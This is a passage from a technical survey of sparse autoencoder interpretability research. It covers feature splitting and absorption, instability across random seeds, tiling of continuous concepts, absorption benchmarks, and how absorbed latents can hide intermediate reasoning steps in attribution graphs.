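An analyst can repair a clean split by taking the union of its parts, counting the concept as present whenever any of them is active. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines such a split formally. One dictionary has a latent with activation $z$. The other divides the inputs into non-overlapping sets and has one latent for each set, with activation $z$ on that set and zero elsewhere. All the latents have the same decoder column. The parts add up to $z$ on every input, so their union is active exactly when the original latent is.

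For absorption, they measure each latent's *energy*, the average of its squared activation, and work out how the energy in a faithful dictionary is divided among the latents of an absorbed one. The absorbing latent gets a share $\varphi$ of the general latent's energy and all of the specific latent's energy. With the rates of the toy model in the previous section, $\varphi$ is 20%, and half of the absorbing latent's energy comes from the general latent.

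A union of all the latents labelled with the parent would therefore still miss that 20%. Adding the absorbing latent would fill the gap, but the analyst would have to identify it first. In the Gemma Scope SAE whose "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short", the latent for the word "short" has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S. That is about a fifth of the main S latent's similarity, so a search for latents aligned with the probe could easily miss it. The "short" latent still contributes about as much of the S direction as the main latent normally would, because it activates about five times as strongly.

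A k-sparse probe would not reveal absorption either, since adding a latent for just one of the many words that begin with S barely changes the probe's F1. Chanin and colleagues use this difference to distinguish absorption from splitting. They look for absorption only among words that the linear probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the letter's split latents.

### Larger dictionaries divide concepts differently

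If splits followed natural divisions in the model, a large enough dictionary might settle on a final list of features. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, a method they call *stitching*. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

Some latents of a larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding them to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstruction, so they carried information it lacked. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 such latents relative to the SAE with 768. One of them activated on the phrase "make sure", which the smaller SAE reconstructed poorly. Most of the remaining latents made reconstruction worse when added, because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. The researchers had to swap them in for their counterparts, which reduced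 L0 on average.

Some of these duplicates resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To examine such mixtures, the researchers built a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder columns of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 columns of a GPT-2 SAE. The column for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

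A model might work out "Germany" on the way to answering a question about Einstein's native language. If the Einstein latent already supplies the "German" direction, an analyst looking for that intermediate variable may see only "Einstein".

Meta-SAEs give good evidence that many latents are mixtures, but they do not provide the missing list of basic features. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the columns. It is also a sparse dictionary whose size the researchers chose, so a different size might give different parts.

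### Different random seeds, different latents

Dictionaries of the same size can also learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on an MLP in Pythia-160m. Both were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. The researchers paired the latents one to one to maximise their overall similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder row and matching by decoder column gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

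Only 42% of the latents were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, trained from different seeds, shared just 30%. Many of the unshared latents had clear, accurate descriptions, so a latent that is easy to interpret may still be specific to one training run.

When a latent fails to reappear in another dictionary, that dictionary may still represent the concept. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. They used a looser test, counting a latent as reappearing if any latent in the other SAE had a similar decoder column. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. The decoder columns of these unstable latents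 still occupied much the same subspace from run to run.

A synthetic experiment suggests why some latents are unstable from run to run. The data had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features lay in one shared plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

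One-to-one pairing also treats a partial match as a failure. Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by letting a latent's energy spread over several counterparts that are active on the same inputs. In two small SAEs for a model trained on children's stories, they found a pair of latents whose top tokens were "mom", "dad" and "my". The first latent had 98.75% of its energy assigned to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's energy, apparently because the second covered a broader range of cases. They caution that such shares depend on the text and the measure of similarity, and do not prove that two latents mean the same thing.

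The differences between seeds are concentrated in minor latents. In three larger models, Suvorikova and colleagues found that the weakest latents, which held about 10% of the energy, accounted for 28–40% of the difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents were rarer than stable ones and often responded to fragments of words, and that removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. A common intermediate variable may therefore be more stable across seeds than these totals suggest, although neither group tested one.

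Seed dependence and absorption also seem to have different causes. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption gets worse with a lower L0 and with longer training, whereas both changes made SAEs trained from different seeds agree more. SAEs with an L1 penalty were especially stable. In the GPT-2 experiments, 0.3% of their latents were unstable at an L0 of 62, compared with 9.8% for TopK SAEs at an L0 of 64, though the L1 SAEs reconstructed less of the activations. But agreement between seeds does not make a dictionary faithful, since every run could absorb the same parent feature.

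### Variables with many values

"Texas" is either present or absent, but some intermediate variables have a range of values. When a model adds a list of numbers, for example, it may keep a running total. Models often represent such quantities as curves or surfaces that occupy several dimensions. A dictionary may cover such a shape with many latents, each active on one small part of it, which is called *tiling*.

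Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of latents. The geometry explains why. If $n$ evenly spaced columns reconstruct every point on a circle of radius one exactly, the average L1 cost is

$$\frac{2\tan(\Delta/2)}{\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{2\pi}{n}.$$

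The penalty is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. It falls because a point halfway between two columns needs both of them, and the pair's penalty is smaller when the columns are closer together. Adding latents keeps lowering the penalty, but by less and less, because it can't fall below 1, the length of the activation.

Small reductions in loss on a common variable can outweigh a large reduction on a rare one. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a shape of this kind and all the others were simple directions. Under unfavourable settings, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because the rest of its latents tiled the shape. A rare intermediate variable could then have no latent. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way. In their experiments with shapes whose distance from the origin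 also varied, further tiling soon stopped reducing the loss.

Tiling does occur in real models. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represented years, weekdays, temperatures, colours and similar concepts. A few latents could in principle span the shape formed by each concept's activations, but the SAEs spread it over many more, with overlapping roles. Most SAEs represented years with some latents for the last digit, which were active once every ten years, and others for the decade. The model's behaviour depended on these shapes. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the average for one weekday to the average for the next, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

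None of these studies examined a running total. If a model represents one the way Llama represents years, an analyst would find no latent for "the total is 87", but latents for "ends in 7" and "in the eighties" would both be active. Taking the union of the latents would help little, because it would show only that some total was present. To find the value, the analyst would have to read the pattern of activity across the whole group.

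The parts of a clean split have the same decoder column and are never active together, so comparing columns is a good way to find them. This method can miss the tiles of a curved shape, because their columns can point in different directions. In a test on colours, weekdays and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity between decoder columns failed to group the right latents. Statistics on which latents tended to be active together or separately worked much better.

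### When finer latents are good enough

A defender of sparse dictionaries can reply that none of this is an error. Lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" are different, and a dictionary that separates them describes the activations more precisely. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different tilings of one shape can be equally valid. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Chanin and colleagues note that whether one "L" latent or two is more useful may depend on the context.

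The reply is sound for an analyst who wants to know what information the activations contain. An analyst who wants to know whether the model computed a particular variable can rely on it only if the latents together cover every case and the analyst can identify them all. The two "L" latents probably come close to meeting these conditions for many words. "Texas" would too, if it were split into a few latents that all had recognisably Texan labels.

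Switching off a "blue square" latent removes the shape along with the colour, just as switching off an absorbing latent removes both parent and child. To intervene on one variable alone, the analyst would also have to isolate the direction that its latents share and change only that.

The reply is weakest when an analyst is asking whether the model uses the same variable for different inputs. Suppose a prompt about Dallas activates one Texas latent and a prompt about El Paso activates another. An analyst comparing the prompts might conclude that the model stores a separate link from each city to "Austin", even if both latents supply the same Texas direction and the same later step uses it.

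## How often latents miss concepts that the model has

To measure how often a latent misses a concept, researchers need an independent way to tell when the model represents that concept, but they rarely have one. They do have one for spelling, so most measurements of absorption use the first letters of words. Only a few tests use variables closer to those in reasoning.

### First letters as a ground truth

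Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word to complete in the same way. A simple program can label every word correctly, and the features are nested because each word implies its first letter. The model's accuracy on this task stays high for long tokens, whereas its accuracy at spelling out the whole word falls.

The researchers trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the activations at the new word's own position, using 80% of the words for training and the rest for testing. If the probe classified a test word correctly, they assumed that the model represented the letter there, so a latent for that letter should have been active too.

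A latent could meet this standard. A ReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the activations exceeds a threshold, which is also how a linear probe classifies, so a latent with the probe's weights would catch every word that the probe catches. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single ReLU latent can pick out a concept perfectly if and only if a flat boundary can separate the concept's cases from all the others. When a trained latent misses a word that the probe catches, the cause must therefore be what the SAE learned.

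For each letter, Chanin and colleagues picked the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. One latent, or at most a couple, usually stood out clearly. These latents did not match the probes' F1 scores in any of the Gemma Scope SAEs. On average they did best at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best L0 varied by letter. Latents for rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs, so no single L0 suits every concept in a dictionary.

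### "Starts with S" and "short"

The "starts with S" latent that does not activate on "short" is number 6510 in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3. Its F1 score is 0.81, so if its precision were perfect, its recall would be $0.81/(2-0.81) = 0.68$, and it would miss almost a third of the words that begin with S.

On "short", a different latent, 1085, is active. It activates on variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so an analyst would label it as being about the word, not spelling. It is only weakly aligned with the probe for S, but it activates so strongly that it contributes about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

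The S direction could be present on "short" without the model using it. Chanin and colleagues tested this with ablations, in which they set one latent at a time to zero and recorded how the model's answer changed. They measured the answer by its logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token. If $g[y]$ is the logit of the correct letter, the measure is

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g[l],$$

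the correct letter's lead over the average wrong one. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself alter the answer.

Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect below 0.5. A fall of 6 divides the odds of "S" against a typical wrong letter by about 400.

The researchers then repeated the ablation after removing the probe's direction from latent 1085. The ablation now removed everything the latent contributed except the S direction, and it no longer had a significant effect. The model had been relying on the S direction, and the latent's other information about "short" made little difference to the answer.

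The model seems to handle "short" much as it handles other words that begin with S. The second ablation showed that its answer for "short" depended on the probe's direction, which those words share. The exception seems to exist only in the dictionary, whose latents alone might suggest that the model uses a general feature for most S words but has memorised the first letter of "short".

### The absorption rate

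To find out how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues turned the case study into an automatic test. For each letter, it works as follows:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. These are the best latent and any others that a k-sparse probe identifies as feature splits.
2. Collect the test words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, take a random 200.
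3. On each of these words, estimate every latent's ablation effect with integrated gradients, a method that approximates ablation by adding up gradients between a baseline input and the real one.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and if its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is then

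$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorptions}}{\text{number of words the linear probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases by hand, but the results do not seem to depend much on the exact values. Most absorbing latents they found had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. They expect any similarity cutoff between 0 and 0.05, and any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0, to work about equally well.

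The absorption rate counts only some of the cases in which latents miss a concept. Suppose the probe classifies 500 words correctly, the main latents do not activate on 100 of them, and 40 of those meet the conditions in step 4. The absorption rate is 8%, but the latents have missed 20% of the words. The other 60 misses may have several causes, and an analyst who wants to know whether inactive latents mean the concept is absent has to consider those causes too.

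The rate also undercounts absorption itself, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. If a main latent activates even weakly, the word never reaches step 3, so the test misses all partial absorption. It also misses cases where two latents share the letter's direction about equally, because neither has the required lead over the other. The researchers accepted this because they wanted to show that absorption occurs in real models, and a strict test makes each positive case more convincing.

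The ablation test also stops working by about layer 18 in Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the final position. After that, changing the activations at the word's own position has almost no effect on the answer, so no latent there can pass the test. Chanin and colleagues therefore report rates only for layers 0 to 17 of the model's 26. They think absorption continues in later layers, but their metric would give a rate near zero there whether or not it does.

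### Wider and sparser dictionaries absorb more

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. The loss calculations predict both trends, partly because a wider dictionary has room for more single-word latents that can absorb a letter. The rate showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17.

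However, SAEs varied widely in which letters they absorbed, so an analyst could infer little about any one latent from its dictionary's average absorption rate.

Absorption also appeared in SAEs that the researchers trained on two other small open models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the early layers of both models and TopK SAEs on the Llama model, whereas Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU design. There were too few of these SAEs to compare the designs carefully.

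In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to change the model's answer by setting the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raising the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual strength. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often worked, but the results for individual words ranged from complete success to no effect. Absorption would produce this pattern, since setting a latent to zero does nothing on a word where it was already inactive, but the experiment did not test whether this was the cause.

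### A score that includes partial absorption

In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) replaced the absorption rate with a continuous score. They had inspected SAEs by hand and found that in some, most absorption was partial or involved several absorbing latents, which the original rate doesn't count. They also dropped the ablation step so that the measure would work at every layer.

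Their score divides up the credit for the letter's direction. On a given word, let $T$ be the amount of the probe's direction in the model's own activation. Let $M$ be the amount that the main latents supply, and $A$ the amount that other latents supply, counting only those that contribute positively. If the probe classifies the word correctly and $M < T$, the score is

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A+M},$$

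and otherwise it is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

The definition has three further settings that could make it stricter, but at their published values they exclude nothing. The minimum cosine similarity between an absorbing latent and the probe is $-1$, the minimum share of $T$ that the absorbing latents must supply is 0, and the maximum number of absorbing latents is the size of the dictionary. Every latent outside the main set therefore counts as an absorber if it contributes even slightly to the letter's direction.

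The invented cases below show how the two measures can differ on the same word. Amounts are shares of $T$, and the proportions in the second case come from the toy model of partial absorption.

| Case | Main latents supply | Other latents supply | Counted in the absorption rate? | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent absorbs the letter completely | 0 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.00 |
| One latent absorbs most of it | 0.22 | 0.78 | No | 0.78 |
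| Two latents share it equally | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 | No | 1.00 |
| Many unrelated latents overlap slightly with the probe | 0.9 | +0.3 and −0.2 | No | 0.25 |

The last case involves no absorption. The main latent is active at nearly full strength, and dozens of unrelated latents point slightly towards or away from the letter's direction. Their contributions almost cancel in the reconstruction, but the score counts only the positive ones. Models pack many features into overlapping directions, so this effect is likely present to some degree on most words. The absorption rate is therefore best read as a low estimate, while the SAEBench score may well be too high. Neither reliably measures the share of cases in which a latent fails.

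The score is more useful for comparing dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000, on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. In the Gemma model, absorption decreased with L0 and increased with dictionary size, as Chanin and colleagues had also found. Size had only a minor effect on one design, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns general and specific latents at several levels. The original design, which uses an L1 penalty, had more absorption than any of the newer ones.

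Larger dictionaries had more absorption, but they also reconstructed the model's activations better and their latents scored higher on automatic interpretability tests. A researcher who chose a dictionary by these two common measures of quality would tend to choose one with more absorption.

Pythia-160M showed substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model may represent first letters and similar concepts only weakly. If so, the score is hard to interpret for this model, because a latent could miss a concept due to the model's weak representation of it rather than a fault in the latent.

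### Transcoders absorb too

Researchers often trace computations with transcoders instead of SAEs, so it would help if transcoders showed less absorption. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, compared the two using SAEBench. They trained TopK SAEs on the MLP outputs of three models, and TopK transcoders on the same MLPs. The paper also introduces *skip transcoders*, which add a direct linear path from input to output so that the latents only have to account for the rest of the output.

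The paper gives an absorption score for each layer, on a scale from 0 to 100. Averaging these over the layers gives the following.

| Model | Layers tested | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 32 | 49 | 41 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 45 | not tested | 46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 30 | not tested | 31 |

Paulo and colleagues call these results noisy, and the scores for individual layers support this. In layer 0 of the Llama model, the SAE scored 80.7 and the skip transcoder 4.7, while in layer 14 the SAE scored 0.1 and the skip transcoder 52.0. The stated uncertainty for a single layer is often around 20 points. The skip transcoder had the lower score in 7 of the 18 layers. The Gemma comparison has another weakness, because the SAEs explained only about a fifth of the variance in the MLP's output, while the skip transcoders explained at least two thirds.

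This is enough to show that transcoders also have absorption, but not to rank the methods. The authors had not expected transcoders to do better, and training rewards absorption in transcoders just as it does in SAEs.

Transcoders did score clearly higher than SAEs on interpretability. A language model read each latent's description and predicted which passages would activate that latent. In Pythia-160M, with 32 active latents, its predictions were right 79% of the time for transcoders and 70% for SAEs. As with larger dictionaries, the descriptions improved without any visible reduction in absorption.

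### Countries, names and other task variables

SAEBench also includes RAVEL, a test developed by Huang and colleagues (2024), whose variables are much closer to "Texas" than a simple property like a word's first letter is. It uses facts about cities and Nobel laureates. For cities, the variables are country, continent and language, and a model could well use one of these as an intermediate step when answering a two-step question about a city.

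The test measures whether an intervention can change one fact without changing the others. For instance, Karvonen and colleagues copied the values of selected latents from "Tokyo" in one prompt to "Paris" in another. The intervention succeeds if the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

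They used 7,000 labelled examples to learn which latents to copy, without assuming that each fact has a single latent, and tested the selection on 3,000 others. A cleanly split variable could still do well, because the selection could include all its parts. For comparison, they trained a supervised method that learns its own directions for each fact, which scored 0.87.

SAEs did best on this test at an L0 above 400, well above the usual range of 20 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that greater sparsity forces several concepts into fewer active latents. If one "Paris" latent supplies both the French language and the location in France, as it would under absorption, no selection of latents can change the country without also changing the language.

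Dictionaries with a higher L0 may score better partly just because they reconstruct activations better, and the test can't rule this out. In most of the other experiments, the researchers added the reconstruction error back after an intervention, but here they left it out because including it slightly lowered the scores. The model therefore loses less information when the reconstruction is more accurate. RAVEL also doesn't record whether a "France" latent failed to activate on "Paris", so it can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

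Another SAEBench test measures how completely a few latents cover a concept. The researchers start with a classifier that has learned to predict someone's profession partly from their gender. They set a few gender-related latents to zero, usually 20, and check whether this removes the classifier's bias. For most designs, larger dictionaries did worse, and this held when the researchers varied the number of latents they removed. So as a dictionary grows, the latents an analyst would pick for a concept seem to account for less of it.

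Researchers had already traced the intermediate variables that GPT-2 small uses for indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", and the model finds it using variables such as which name appears twice and where it appears. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) builds a supervised dictionary with directions for these known variables and compares it with SAEs trained on the task's sentences or on ordinary web text.

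The SAEs found some interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model's answers than the supervised dictionary did. Makelov and colleagues describe two ways the SAEs went wrong. In *over-splitting*, an SAE divided a binary variable among many latents that were harder to interpret. In *occlusion*, an SAE failed to learn a variable that affected the answer because another variable that was only slightly stronger overshadowed it.

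Occlusion does not require nesting, so it is another reason a variable might have no latent. These experiments used early SAEs on a small model. They are evidence that such failures can happen to variables known to matter, but they do not measure how often the failures happen in current dictionaries.

Mueller and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *MIB: A Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*. One of its two tracks tests how well methods locate a known causal variable in a model's activations. A method breaks an activation vector into parts, selects the parts that should carry the variable, and replaces them with the corresponding parts from another input. If the selection is right, the model's answer changes as it would if only that variable had changed. Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns directions for the variable from examples, performed best.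 SAE latents did no better than neurons, the original coordinates of the activation vector.

That result is compatible with SAEBench, where a probe that read only a few SAE latents classified texts much better than one that read the same number of the model's own coordinates. The 35 classification tasks included recognising a text's language, topic or programming language. For these tasks, Karvonen and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over a text of up to 128 tokens, so a latent for French text could be inactive on a fifth of the French words and still have a high average. In a causal test, the selected latents must contain the variable on the particular input that the researcher changes. The causal test, unlike the classification tasks, resembles the situation of an analyst who looks for "Texas" in one prompt about Dallas.

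### Measurements beyond spelling

Research on newer dictionaries still mostly uses the first-letter task. For example, *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it to measure absorption and splitting, and counts a latent as representing a letter if its F1 score is above 0.4. This is a low threshold, since a latent with perfect precision would pass it with a recall of just over 25%.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured absorption in families of related concepts as well as in first letters. Their new SAE design gives each feature a group of directions instead of one. In GPT-2, it showed less absorption than ordinary SAEs of matched budget, although it reconstructed activations less well. The reduction implies that ordinary SAEs absorb concepts other than letters, but the comparison does not show how often absorption would mislead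 an analyst.

Dalili and Mahdavi also studied one concept in detail in a larger model, Mistral-7B. In layer 8, the activations for the twelve months lie on a ring in calendar order, and moving an activation around the ring changes the probabilities the model gives to month names. In an SAE for this layer, they found 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the model's representation of months supplied only 28% of the total activation of the 77, so an analyst who found only those 12 would have missed most of it.

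Their theory explains why the number can be so large. Suppose a feature occupies $d$ dimensions and the dictionary may use at most $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$. If the feature takes a continuous range of values in those dimensions at a strength $t$, then reconstructing all of them to within an error $\varepsilon$ requires at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

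latents, where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the error. For a ring in a plane with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number of latents needed. With two active latents the requirement disappears, because two directions span the plane. The months are only twelve points and not a continuous range, so the bound does not strictly apply to them, but it shows how a tight limit on active latents can scatter one variable over a large part of a dictionary.

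### From letters to reasoning steps

The first-letter results show that absorption happens in real models, that the absorbed direction can carry information the model uses, and that absorption can go unnoticed when a latent has a convincing label. The mechanism isn't specific to spelling, so absorption should also happen where a model represents "Dallas" and "Texas" together, and more often in wider and sparser dictionaries.

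The rates differ widely between letters in one SAE and between SAEs for one letter, so there is little reason to expect an average over 26 letters to predict the rate for an American state. An analyst who finds a "Texas" latent inactive needs to know that latent's recall on the same kind of prompt.

Spelling is probably a bad case for absorption in some respects. The word "short" begins with S in every sentence, so it is perfectly nested within the concept "begins with S", and common words often have latents of their own. In the model, the concept of a city may be nested less perfectly within the concept of its state, and many cities may be too rare to have a latent that could absorb anything.

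In other respects, spelling may be too easy a test. First letters are common, and every letter that starts a reasonable number of words gets at least one recognisable latent, but a rare intermediate variable may have none. A letter's examples are also spread over a huge number of words, so absorbing one word hardly affects recall. A few famous cities could account for most mentions of a state, so absorbing them could lower recall much more. A model may also not compute a reasoning variable until the later layers, or may hold it at the final position, where there are no results for the ablation-based absorption rate.

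RAVEL and the causal-variable benchmark test something closer to reasoning, and their results are not reassuring. But both measure how well latents work for interventions, not how often a latent is inactive while the model is using its variable. To measure the latter for "Texas", researchers would have to assemble questions about many Texan cities, show for each question that the model computes the state and relies on it, and then check whether the latent is active.

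## How a silent latent becomes a missing step in a circuit diagram

To study how a model reached a particular answer, researchers often draw an attribution graph, which shows how latents influenced each other and the output on a single prompt. The graph includes only active latents. If the model computes "Texas" as an intermediate step toward "Austin" but the "Texas" latent doesn't activate, the graph has no node for that step, and the step's contribution appears elsewhere in the graph.

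### Building a graph for one prompt

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to predict the outputs of all of a model's MLPs, then ran the model with those predictions in place of the MLPs. This *replacement model* computes with latents that people can label, but it only approximates the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model built from a CLT with 10 million latents gave the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

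To study one prompt, they correct the replacement model so that it matches the original exactly. They measure the difference between each MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction, and add it back as a constant. They also freeze the *attention patterns*, which determine how much each token position draws from every other, and the factors by which the model rescales its activations.

With these frozen, the connection between any two latents is linear. An active latent $s$ adds its decoder column to the residual stream, and the stream and the attention heads carry it to the place where the encoder of a later latent $t$ reads. The edge from $s$ to $t$ is

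$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount by which one unit of $s$ raises the input of $t$ along all these paths. The edges into a latent add up to its total input. A silent latent has $a_s = 0$, so it contributes nothing and the graph leaves it out.

Besides the active latents, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely outputs, and the differences that the researchers added back (*error nodes*).

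With attention frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions, but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which of three years World War II ended in, it correctly answered "B", for 1945. The graph traced this answer to a latent that activates on tokens following "(b)". It did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that computation affected where the model attended. A step can therefore be missing from a graph even if the dictionary is perfect.

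A full graph can have millions of edges for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The resulting matrix $A$ gives the share of each node's input that comes from each other node.
2. Add up the paths of every length: $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$.
3. Read off each node's total influence on the outputs from $B$, weighting each output by its probability.
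4. Sort the nodes by influence, and keep them from the top down for as long as the running total is at most 80% of the sum.
5. Prune the edges between the remaining nodes in a similar way, keeping about 98% of the remaining influence.

The researchers call these thresholds arbitrary. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. On one prompt about an acronym, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236.

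Analysts then group nodes by hand into supernodes. For example, in a graph for the made-up name "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treated the three as one node. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) have since released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for building, viewing and testing such graphs.

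### The Dallas graph, where the step appeared

Lindsey and colleagues used this method, with a CLT of 30 million latents, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Their graph did contain the intermediate step, Texas. A group of "Dallas" latents activated a group of "Texas" latents, while "capital" latents activated a "say a capital" group, which promotes saying the name of a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together promoted "say Austin".

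The graph also had a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the main connections it shows on Haiku itself. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

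They also replaced the intermediate variable. They found a group of "California" latents in the graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the "California" group on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention.

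The swap is the best evidence of the set because the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot explain "Sacramento". Some later step must take a representation of a state and produce its capital.

Absorption and splitting did not hide the variable here. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their published examples from the successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They do not report how many of the other prompts involved a missing latent.

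### If "Dallas" absorbed "Texas"

Suppose, hypothetically, that the model computes exactly what it did before, but the dictionary has absorbed "Texas" into "Dallas". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the dictionary be an ordinary transcoder, whose latents write at one layer only. (The next section covers CLTs, which can also skip steps by writing across layers.)

At the "Dallas" position, an MLP in a middle layer writes a Texas direction $t$ and a direction $c$ for other facts about the city, where $t$ and $c$ are orthogonal unit vectors. A later latent, "say Austin", receives 3 units of input for each unit of $t$ and 0.4 for each unit of $c$. It also receives 2 units from "say a capital".

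A faithful dictionary has a "Texas" latent with column $t$ and a "Dallas" latent with column $c$, both active at strength 1. Their edges to "say Austin" are 3 and 0.4. In the absorbed dictionary, the "Dallas" latent has the column $(t+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and is active at $\sqrt{2}$, so its edge is

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{3 + 0.4}{\sqrt{2}} = 3.4.$$

The "Texas" latent is silent and has no node. All of its influence now appears in the edge from "Dallas".

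Suppose that a different model has memorised the answer. Its MLP writes a direction $m$, unrelated to Texas, in place of $t$. Training created $m$ for Dallas alone, and its only effect is to give "say Austin" 3 units of input. A dictionary for this model would have one latent for Dallas, with the column $(m+c)/\sqrt{2}$, and the latent's edge would also be 3.4.

| Edge into "say Austin" | Two steps, faithful dictionary | Two steps, partial absorption | Two steps, full absorption | Memorised answer |
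|---|---|---|---|---|
| From "Texas" | 3.00 | 0.66 | none | none |
| From "Dallas" | 0.40 | 2.74 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| From "say a capital" | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Total input | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.40 |

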